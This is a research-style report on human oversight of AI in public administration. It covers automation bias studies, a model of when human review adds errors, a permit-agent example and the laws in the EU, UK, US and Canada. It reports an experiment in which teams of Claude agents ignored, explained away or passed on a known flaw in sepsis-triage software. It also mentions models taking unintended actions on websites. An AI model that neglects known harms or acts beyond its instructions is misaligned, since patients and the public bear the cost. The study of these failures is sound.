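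With the generic version, participants became less likely to choose Italians. Its effect on gender bias is less clear. Without AI, participants favoured women, and the fair version removed this preference. The study's summary reports that the generic version turned choices against women, but the detailed results describe only a reduced bias against men. Among male participants, however, the bias did turn against women. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

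Participants' own preferences also influenced their choices, but about as strongly without AI as with it. Participants who had said beforehand that they preferred Italian applicants chose more Italians in either case. The AI therefore doesn't seem to have given people a new excuse to act on their prejudices, contrary to what a theory of selective adherence to algorithms would predict.

The second school board study tested selective adherence directly. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave the low-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one. The 792 participants of Dutch descent dismissed the teacher in 12.3% of cases when the surname was Moroccan and 8.6% when it was Dutch. This suggests selective adherence, but the difference is statistically significant only on a test that assumes its direction in advance, and it is no longer significant when participants who misread the task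 are excluded.

Most of the difference came from people who thought that consultants had produced the score. They dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher about twice as often as the teacher with a Dutch name (12.9% compared with 6.2%). Among people who thought that an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. This contrast could be due to chance, but it does not support the fear that a machine's apparent neutrality makes prejudice worse. The civil servants in the third study showed the opposite pattern, dismissing 5.0% of the low-scoring teachers with a Moroccan name and 8.3% of those with a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made these civil servants more alert to discrimination. They also regard the scandal as an example of selective adherence, although the benefits agency later compared files and found no sign that staff had been harsher towards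 the people its model selected.

Evidence from American courts is more worrying because it includes real decisions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson's study of Kentucky, which in 2011 began requiring judges to consult a risk score before deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial. Judges released more people at first, but within a few years they had almost returned to their old habits. They were also more likely to override a low risk score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one. In laboratory experiments by Green and Chen, members of the public followed a risk score more closely when it was high for a Black defendant or low for a white one.

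A 2025 University of Washington experiment with 528 participants found much stronger deference than any of these. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that participants who received hiring recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, though this is the experiment's highest figure, not an average. Without AI, people chose candidates from different groups at equal rates, which suggests that a biased system can create discrimination among people who otherwise show none.

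### Reviewing a language model's work

In these experiments, people mostly received a score, a grade or a simple recommendation. A language model can also give its reasons in fluent text and cite its sources, as an AI agent drafting a benefit decision would. Two 2026 experiments, one in a legal setting and one in medicine, tested how people review such advice.

The legal experiment concerned default judgments, in which a court rules against somebody who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County respond, so the court's staff are often the only people who check whether the claim is sound. They have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases that the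 court had approved without using AI. The court should have refused 4% of them and reduced the amount owed in another 10%.

The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. It searches the case file, states whether each requirement is met and highlights the passages that support its answer. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases to review. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement.

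The assistant helped most when students had to search many pages for a fact. For example, they made 62% fewer errors with the assistant when checking the balance owed. Their accuracy barely changed when they only had to compare the amount requested with the amount in the original complaint, although they missed fewer mismatches with the assistant. Serious defects were too rare to support firm conclusions. In each group, 11 of the 204 reviews concerned a case that the court should have refused, and students caught nine of the 11 with the assistant and eight without it.

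Students noticed most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working without it tended to avoid. Averaged over the study's seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for the two together. The assistant clearly improved the students' work, but it is much less certain that the students improved the assistant's, because the difference between 93% and 94% was not statistically significant. The result is good news for a court that will employ reviewers anyway. For a government that wants to know what its reviewers add, the relevant figure is the difference of about one percentage point between the assistant alone and the two together.

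Unlike court staff, the students were new to the work, had up to ten minutes for each case and followed an explicit checklist, which may have improved their accuracy even without AI. Experienced staff in a hurry might gain more from the assistant or check its output less carefully.

Physicians also became more accurate with a language model, but they often gave up correct answers when the model was wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions first alone and then with a model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong took the model's advice 64% of the time when it was right, but those who had been right kept their answer only 65% of the time when the model was wrong.

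The physicians were more likely to accept the model's advice when it came with a citation, whether the advice was right or wrong. They accepted 77% of its correct advice when a citation supported it and 34% when none did. They resisted 92% of its wrong advice without a citation, but only 35% with one. Answers with citations may also have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

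Worledge and colleagues had added citations for the opposite reason, to help users catch mistakes. Both results can be right. A law student who wants the date of the last payment can find it by clicking on a citation. A doctor can check a citation and remain mistaken about what is wrong with a particular patient, because even a genuine and relevant medical source may not settle that. Benefit decisions include both kinds of question. A caseworker can verify a rent figure from the highlighted line of a lease, but a highlighted payslip would only confirm that the father's income went up in March, and she would still have to think to ask why.

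### Why the results conflict

The experiments disagree partly because they measure different things as automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from an algorithm with advice from human experts, Horowitz and Kahn counted changed answers, and the University of Washington experiment compared people who had AI advice with people who had none. Reviewers who follow advice equally from any source could show no automation bias on the first measure and a great deal on the last.

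People's responses to an AI recommendation also depend on their other information and existing preferences. The school board had a clear written warning that the score might be wrong. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study had just written down which kinds of applicant they preferred, and may have stuck to those preferences. In the University of Washington experiment, people without AI had no overall preference between the groups, so participants may have seen little reason to resist a recommendation. These differences could explain why agreement with the AI was 90% in one hiring experiment and 55% in another.

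Participants in the aircraft and medical experiments gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. A caseworker who approves an agent's finished letter sees the agent's answer first and may never form her own opinion. Unlike a volunteer, she may also work for an office that measures how many files she closes. Experiments of this kind probably underestimate how often officials with heavy workloads follow bad advice.

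People could come to rely on an AI system more or less over time. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A caseworker who has seen an agent get 500 files right has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. But Kentucky's judges followed their risk scores less as the years passed. An experiment that lasts twelve minutes or four hours can't show which would happen in a benefits office.

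### When review adds mistakes

A reviewer can correct the agent's wrong decisions but can also overturn right ones. Suppose the agent decides a share *e* of cases wrongly, and people review a share *r* of all cases. They correct a wrong decision with probability *d* and overturn a right one with probability *f*. The wrong decisions that remain are *e*(1 − *rd*), and the right decisions that reviewers spoil add (1 − *e*)*rf*. The final error rate is therefore:

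*e*(1 − *rd*) + (1 − *e*)*rf*

The table applies this to 1,000 cases, all checked by reviewers who catch half of the wrong decisions (*d* = 0.5) and overturn one in twenty of the right ones (*f* = 0.05). These figures are illustrative and don't come from any of the experiments.

| Agent's error rate | Wrong before review | Wrong decisions reviewers miss | Right decisions reviewers overturn | Wrong after review |
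| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 4% | 40 | 20 | 48 | 68 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 |

If an agent gets 10% of 1,000 decisions wrong, human review lowers the number of errors slightly, from 100 to 95. If it gets only 2% wrong, the same reviewers increase the number of errors from 20 to 59. The reviewers are equally skilled in both cases, but in the second there are far fewer wrong decisions for them to fix and more right ones for them to change by mistake.

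Review lowers the error rate only if it removes more errors, *erd*, than it adds, (1 − *e*)*rf*, which requires *e* to be greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*), or about 9% here. The share of cases reviewed affects the size of the benefit or harm but not this threshold. If people reviewed a random half of the 2% agent's cases, about 40 errors would remain, compared with 59 if they reviewed every case. That is still twice as many as with no review.

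Better detection alone would not solve the problem, because reviewers also overturn correct decisions. An agent with a 2% error rate makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. Reviewers who caught all 20 but overturned one in twenty of the correct decisions would leave 49 errors. If they caught only half the mistakes, they would reduce the total number of errors only by wrongly overturning fewer than about one correct decision in a hundred.

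Automation bias and algorithm aversion fit into the same formula. A reviewer with extreme automation bias approves everything, so *d* and *f* are both zero and the error rate doesn't change. A reviewer with algorithm aversion overturns more decisions of both kinds. If *d* and *f* both double, the 9% threshold doesn't move, so telling reviewers to be more sceptical helps only if they also get better at telling good decisions from bad ones. Selective adherence is harder to see in an average, because reviewers might correct mistakes for one group of claimants but not for another.

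In the default judgment experiment, the assistant was wrong about 7% of the time, and students who worked with it were wrong about 6% of the time. If that small difference is real, the students reduced errors even though the assistant's error rate was below the 9% threshold, so they must have been better than the hypothetical reviewers in the table at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

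The formula treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but *d* may well fall as agents improve, because the remaining mistakes are likely to be subtler and, judging by Lyell and Coiera's finding, people will look less hard for them. The formula also assumes that the reviewed cases are no more likely to contain mistakes than the others. If the 2% agent could pick out 100 doubtful cases that contained 12 of its 20 mistakes, reviewing only those cases would reduce the total from 20 to about 18. But no person would review the other eight mistakes, which might include the family's back pay.

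An office may also have reasons to accept more errors in total. Suppose all 1,000 cases are recommendations to end a family's benefit, and 20 are wrong. Review saves ten of those families from losing money they need, while 49 others keep payments they aren't entitled to. Errors rise from 20 to 59 under the formula, but a parliament could reasonably prefer this result. The formula also leaves out goals other than accuracy, such as accountability, and any later mistakes that a reviewer prevents by reporting a fault in the agent.

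A benefits agency can estimate all four numbers by having experienced staff re-examine a random sample of its files, but a foreign ministry has too few similar crises to do the same.

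## What changes when an AI system acts in many steps?

Standard human review treats each case as one decision that a reviewer accepts or overturns. An AI agent makes many smaller choices before reaching that decision, and some of them take effect immediately. Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that a human in the loop could preserve accountability when software supported separate decisions. With agents, that person often sees only the end of a long chain of choices.

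### One permit application

Permits are a likely early use for agents. In June 2026 the British government unveiled two AI tools to speed up planning applications in England, according to Eichler's *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled* (2026). A Seattle tool checks building plans against the city's rules and could halve the time a permit takes. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) lists misread building rules among the tool's main risks and classes it as support for officials, whereas an agent could run the whole application.

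Suppose a homeowner wants to add a room with a small kitchen so that her father can live with her. The city's rules class this as an extension because he will share her front door and her bills. But the AI agent records the room as a separate new home because the plans show a kitchen.

| Step | What the agent does | What an official could do | What the official would see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
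| Reading the application | Records the room as a new home | Correct one field | One entry among dozens, with no sign of doubt |
| Choosing the rules | Retrieves the parking and flood rules for new homes | Ask why these rules apply | An accurate list of rules for new homes |
| Gathering evidence | Writes to the highways and flood departments, notifies the neighbours and asks the homeowner for a flood survey | Hold the letters before they go out | Routine letters, each correct for a new home |
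| Weighing the replies | Finds that the plot has too few parking spaces | Compare the replies with the plans | Accurate answers to the wrong question |
| Drafting the decision | Writes a refusal | Reject or rewrite it | A consistent letter that cites a real rule |
| Carrying it out | Sends the refusal and closes the file | Reopen the case | Nothing, unless the homeowner complains |

An official could correct the mistake at the first step in seconds, but she has little reason to look there. By the time she reads the refusal, the highways department has confirmed that a new home needs two parking spaces, and five neighbours have objected to a rental flat. The agent's mistake produced this evidence, though it looks independent. If she checks every statement in the letter against its source, she will find nothing wrong. To help the homeowner, she has to doubt a category that two other departments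 seem to have accepted.

Some of the harm comes before the refusal. The homeowner has paid for a flood survey she didn't need, and her neighbours think she is building a flat to let. Winning an appeal won't undo either. In diplomacy, even gathering facts can do damage, because an agent that asks another government about a border crossing reveals what its own ministry is interested in.

The homeowner can at least appeal against a refusal. If an agent asked applicants in one district for more paperwork than everyone else, many of them might give up without being refused. Burke (2026), an official at the UK government's Scotland Office, uses planning applications as an example in *Agency and Accountability in the Age of Agentic AI* and warns that when such patterns appear, "there may be no single decision to challenge". Burke adds that an agent may have acted at scale before anyone notices the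 problem.

Even a reliable agent will often make a mistake somewhere in a long case. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98% per step, an agent completes ten steps without a mistake in about 82% of cases. Seattle DJC's *Can AI be used to speed the permitting process?* (2026) reports that one permit tool was 87% accurate in finding problems with an application's completeness and 92% accurate in assessing whether the design complied with the rules. If those errors were independent, an agent that needed one check of each kind would get both right about 80% of the time.

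Real steps aren't independent. An agent may notice that a reply doesn't fit the plans and go back to correct its own mistake, which would make it more reliable than the calculation suggests. But one wrong category can make every later step wrong. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that early errors compound over every later step when there is nothing to check a long plan against.

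### Offices that give approval once

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government AI into five types. The simplest are hand-coded rules, such as Robodebt's income averaging. "Glass-box" systems learn their rules from data, but experts can still inspect them, unlike "black-box" systems. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come next, followed by agentic systems.

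The overseer of an agent mainly has to ask whether the process has suitable limits and whether somebody can intervene while it is running, rather than whether a particular result is correct. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that oversight must therefore move from evaluating results afterwards to monitoring the system as it works. They also expect responsibility to become harder to assign, because an outcome may come from an ongoing process rather than a single decision by one official.

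This part of the typology is mostly theoretical, since Rystrøm and colleagues consider agentic systems in government to be at an early stage. But they reviewed 91 influential papers on AI in government and found that the conclusions in 41% of them were broader than the systems studied could support. Experiments with risk scores and single recommendations therefore may not predict how well people will oversee agents.

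Government offices may not be set up for continuous monitoring. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, identify five things an agency needs before it can use agents responsibly:

- a clear division of responsibility among the departments involved
- a view of what the agent is doing while it runs
- tests of the whole task before launch, designed with the staff who do the work
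- protection against attacks and data leaks
- independent audits

They then interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. In these organisations, separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility could veto a digital project. Project teams consulted these units when a project began or changed, for example when it started to process a new kind of data. Oversight generally stopped once the units had approved.

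Under such a system, the permit agent might pass every check in January and misclassify the homeowner's room in June, and no new review would be required because the project hasn't changed. The compliance units couldn't review each of the agent's actions either, because there would be far too many. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the department using the agent has to take on much of the daily supervision, with some central oversight remaining.

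The interviews also suggest why this will be difficult. Officials outside the digital units already had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and they saw tasks such as overseeing imperfect software as a burden. Some project teams had such adversarial relations with the compliance units that they scaled back their plans before asking for approval. Only one interviewee knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

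Six interviews are a small basis for general claims, and all six officials came from an AI course that Schmitz coordinated. They described the oversight of existing digital projects, so the conclusion about agents is an inference. It is reasonable, though, because an office that stops checking ordinary software after approval is unlikely to watch an agent more closely unless it changes its procedures.

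Mistakes are also harder to correct when agents from different organisations interact. If the permit department's agent misleads the highways department, the city can inspect both departments and tell them who must correct the mistake. It has no such power over an agent used by the homeowner or a water company. Reid and colleagues point out that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. The city could stop its own agent, but it couldn't make the water company's agent withdraw a message or explain why it sent it.

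### How software developers oversee agents

Software developers have more experience with agents than most officials do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers in summer 2025. They set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work. When they did notice a problem halfway through, some found that correcting the agent didn't work and that they had to stop it and start again. Starting again is usually possible with code, but a permit office can't take back a letter it has already sent to the neighbours.

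Some developers read every line of code that would go into an important system. Many also relied on shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or skimming its explanations. They tended to trust the agent most in areas they knew least about. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. When the agent fixed a mistake, it might also change other parts of the code, so the developer had to review everything again.

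One popular shortcut was to run automated tests and accept the code if it passed. Permit offices have no equivalent, because no automated test can settle whether a room with a kitchen is a separate home. But a permit file is usually much shorter than a large program, so an official could read all of it.

These developers may have been unusually well placed to oversee agents. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as do Dhanorkar and colleagues, and most had generous resources and years of programming experience. They also gave agents fairly small tasks, so watching the agents mattered less. Agents that work for longer would need more attention while they run and leave more to review afterwards.

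People may also become worse at overseeing agents the longer they use them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies to agents an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less its operator practises the skills needed to take over when it fails. An official who hasn't classified a building application for two years is less likely to question the category the agent assigns. The evidence comes largely from other kinds of automation and other uses of AI, so the size of the effect in a permit office is unknown.

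Asking for approval at every step would give the official a chance to catch the wrong category early. But an office that handles 50 applications a day, with six steps in each, would then need 300 approvals a day. With that many requests, officials may start approving them without checking. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have both described this "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability. Microsoft has argued for review by exception, limited to uncertain or high-impact actions. That approach would probably have missed the permit agent's first mistake, which would have seemed neither uncertain nor high-impact.

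### Fewer staff, more applications

Rudolf Rojas, the US Agriculture Department official who called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026, wants agents to do the work "and then report back to us". Will reports that he would still give them minimal privileges, and would let them work without a person in the loop only if the agency had a sound risk management framework, had analysed its networks and kept a protected zone within them. He also wants continuous monitoring of the networks and tools.

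These precautions limit what an agent can reach if it malfunctions or someone attacks it. Such limits matter. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on websites, including government ones (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). But the precautions wouldn't help the homeowner, because the permit agent misclassified her room while acting within its permissions.

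At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favour of keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, which leaves the adult responsible for the consequences. The two officials were talking mainly about security, and they disagree less than they seem to, because Rojas was describing what his agency has the resources to do, and Phogat was describing who should answer for the result. If both are right, agencies will be responsible for decisions they don't have the staff to check.

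AI is also increasing the work that reaches government offices. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 potential cases from 11 jurisdictions in which AI seems to have led the public to send more requests or more complicated ones. Officials blamed AI in 58 cases, and other sources did so in the remaining 26. In 87% of the cases, people used language models to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves, so most of this increase came before the public made much use of agents that can fill in and submit forms.

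Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. A court with 55% more cases and the same staff has about 35% less time for each case.

The dataset can't show how much of any increase AI caused. Demand for public services rises for many reasons, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. The search covered only cases where someone had publicly blamed AI, so it may have missed others. The strain has been moderate so far, and some of it may be a good sign, because people who once found a form too difficult can now claim what the law allows them.

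Governments responded to the extra demand with their own AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases. In 14, they made requests harder to submit, for example by limiting access. Fees and in-person appointments can keep out poorer people with a good claim. AI tools avoid that problem, but if an applicant's software writes a long submission and the office's software summarises it, the official may never read what the applicant wanted to say.

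### Teams of agents

An office with too much work for one agent may divide it among several. For example, one could read building plans, another consult departments and a third draft decisions. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of Anthropic's Claude models behave as safely as the same model working alone.

In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between them. Each team had a manager and eight programmers.

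With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. But when the agents' task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A government therefore can't infer how safely a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or assume that a more capable model will solve the problem.

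Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents that would prevent a harm when alone fail to do so in a team. Using another AI model to read the agents' records, they found that teams were less likely than agents working alone to test the finished software, discover that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the work, and when they did find a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

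Across all five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team. Adjusting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes reduced the difference to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility may explain the gap, but this result doesn't prove it, and the explanation fitted the news task less well. The same diffusion could plausibly happen in a permit office, where the agent that drafts the refusal has no instruction to question the category and the agent that chose the category never sees the refusal.

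Several obvious remedies didn't reliably work. Agents that reviewed each other's work still fell short, even when told to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for the whole system didn't close the gap. A group chat helped two of the models somewhat.

Naming one agent as safety lead, with the authority to change any part of the software, worked much better. In the sepsis task, it raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the manager increased the gain to 32 points, and this combination was also the most reliable in the news task. An independent ethics lead brought a similar benefit to teams writing consulting proposals, at least with an older Claude model.

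The experiments used only Claude models and goals that were deliberately impossible to reconcile. In the sepsis task, a higher safety score meant spending more money, so the teams with a safety lead had chosen a different balance between lives and cost. Most people would probably prefer that balance, but in government somebody with public authority should choose it. The safety lead was also an AI agent. In a permit office, such an agent might correct the homeowner's category before any letters went out, and no official would learn that the other agents had got it wrong.

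## What human involvement does the law require?

None of the main laws on automated decisions would count it as human involvement when one AI agent corrects another's mistake without any official knowing, even if the correction gets a homeowner her permit. The laws agree on little else. Most of the EU's protection begins only when a machine decides alone or when the decision falls in an area listed as sensitive. Germany lets a public office decide without human involvement if the law leaves no room for judgment.

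The European Union has two overlapping sets of rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems used for certain purposes, even if a person makes the final decision. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but relaxed its rules on automated decisions in 2025. The US and Canadian federal governments rely mainly on instructions to their own agencies.

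| Rule | What triggers it | What a person must be able to do | What the citizen can demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | A machine alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Change the result, or the decision still counts as the machine's | Depends on the law that permits the automation |
| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | An AI system serves a listed high-risk purpose, such as assessing benefit claims | Understand, override and stop the system | An explanation of the system's role |
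| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A serious decision lacks "meaningful human involvement" | Look at the case again on request | Information, a hearing of their views, human intervention, a challenge |
| US: memorandum M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Oversee the system and intervene | Human review and an appeal, where appropriate |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A system makes or helps to make an administrative decision | Make the final decision, at the two highest impact levels | An explanation and information about ways to appeal |
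| Germany: Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | A machine alone issues an administrative decision | Nothing, if a law permits it and no discretion exists | The ordinary objection and appeal |

### Which decisions the rules cover

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way, as ending a family's benefit clearly does. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises the automation and protects the person's interests. Public offices mostly rely on the third exception.

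Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an office could easily avoid it by having a caseworker sign whatever the machine produces. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018. The guidelines treat a decision as solely automated unless somebody with the authority and competence to change it has actually considered it.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further and ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. A German had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a large credit agency, gave the lender a poor score. When the applicant asked for an explanation, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information while lenders made the decisions. According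 to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to.

An AI agent's recommendation to end a benefit could count as a decision for the same reason. If so, the official who approves 400 recommendations a day would not exempt her office from Article 22 by doing so. But the Court did not specify how much reliance is too much, and its case involved two separate companies, whereas a benefits office usually runs its own agent. A high rate of agreement between the official and the agent would not by itself establish that the agent's recommendations are decisions.

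Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling (using personal data to evaluate people or make predictions about them). The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can issue regulations on which kinds of involvement qualify. Britain now generally allows solely automated decisions with safeguards, while the EU still forbids them with exceptions. Britain keeps the stricter approach for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

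The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, whether or not a person makes the final decision. High-risk purposes include assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits. A system isn't high-risk if it only does a narrow or preparatory task that doesn't materially influence the outcome. That exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so an agent that evaluates a family's finances would almost certainly be high-risk even if it only made recommendations. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

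The case for including building permits is weaker, because the list doesn't name them and a permit for an extra room is hard to describe as an essential benefit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gives tools that score applications for public permits and licences as an example of systems outside the high-risk group that can be biased. The Act may therefore not require human oversight of the agent that mistook the homeowner's extension for a new home.

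An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to important government services. An agency could argue that its caseworker's judgement, rather than the agent's recommendation, was the principal basis. Canada's directive is wider because it covers any system that assists or replaces the judgement of federal officials in administrative decisions.

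### What the person must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act has the most detailed description of a competent overseer. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
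- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The duty to watch a system during use suits AI agents better than a single final check. But Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop can be enough. The exception is identifying people by their faces or other biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

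Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, and it rightly singles out systems that make recommendations to people. However, awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning didn't make professionals follow the biased system any less than the fair one. A developer could meet this part of Article 14 with an on-screen warning that caseworkers soon stop reading.

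Article 26 also requires the office that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* also requires public authorities to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. An overseer with 72 seconds per file can hardly use the powers that the Act gives her, though an office could argue that "support" includes neither limit.

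Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gives more practical advice in its guidance on AI and data protection. Reviewers must do more than routinely apply a recommendation. They should weigh it alongside all the available data and other relevant factors, and they need the authority to go against it. A caseworker who reads only the agent's letter about the father's pay would fail this test, while one who asked why his income had doubled would pass, even if she then agreed with the agent. This is guidance rather than statute, so a court could interpret "meaningful" differently.

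M-25-21 required US agencies to provide suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability for high-impact AI, to train the people who operate it and to test it before use. Agencies had a year to comply, and then had to stop using any system that did not meet the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement in writing if, for example, it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. An office with too few staff to review an AI agent's work might try to use that exception, though the memorandum required officials to reconsider waivers regularly.

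Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the US states building stronger frameworks for public-sector AI, with inventories, impact assessments and human review. Montana's 2025 law requires a person in an appropriate position of responsibility to review certain AI decisions and recommendations that affect people's rights. Spatola supports these laws but worries that they will lead to confusing "human presence with human judgment". He wants agencies to test whether reviewers can still detect a system's errors after long exposure to it. None of the rules in the table clearly requires such testing.

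Canada's directive is the clearest about who must decide. Before a department starts using a system, it completes a questionnaire that assigns one of four impact levels:

| Level | Expected effects of the decision | Who may make it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | Moderate impact, likely reversible and short-term | The system alone |
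| III | High impact, difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high impact, irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision |

Levels III and IV also require people to intervene at specific points in the process. That would help with agents, because an official might catch a wrong category before later steps depend on it. But the department scores its own system, and a lower score saves it the cost of human decision-makers.

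### What the citizen can demand

The GDPR can guarantee less human involvement in government decisions than in company decisions. If a company automates a decision under the exceptions for contracts or consent, the customer has at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The GDPR doesn't set this minimum when a law authorises the automation. That law must include "suitable measures" to protect people. The GDPR's introductory text mentions human intervention as one such measure, but that text isn't binding by itself. A benefit claimant's right to reach a person may therefore depend on national legislation.

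Claimants have a right to information about how an automated decision works. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. Giving them a complicated formula isn't enough, but telling them how different data would have changed the result may help. Such an explanation might show the family that the benefit would have continued if the father's March pay had been lower, which would point them to the back pay.

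Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to an explanation to cases where a person made the final decision. Someone harmed by a decision can ask the office to explain the role a high-risk system played and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't require the office to reconsider the decision, so the claimant still has to appeal to get it changed.

British safeguards are more complete on paper. An office that makes a serious decision solely by automated means must inform the person, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the decision. But if a caseworker's involvement counts as meaningful, these safeguards don't apply, and the claimant must rely on the ordinary process for challenging benefit decisions. A claimant whose case first went to a mediocre human reviewer may therefore have fewer rights under data protection law than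 one whose case had no human reviewer.

M-25-21 instructs US agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and allows them to use an existing appeals process. But courts generally don't let individuals enforce internal instructions like this one. M-25-21 also doesn't bind the states, which run most of the large welfare programmes.

The right to a hearing while payments continue probably protects poor American families better than any of the newer AI safeguards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ended their payments. They could appear in person, question witnesses against them and get a decision with reasons from an impartial official. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, because those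 benefits don't depend on financial need and medical evidence is easier to assess on paper.

### Laws that permit full automation

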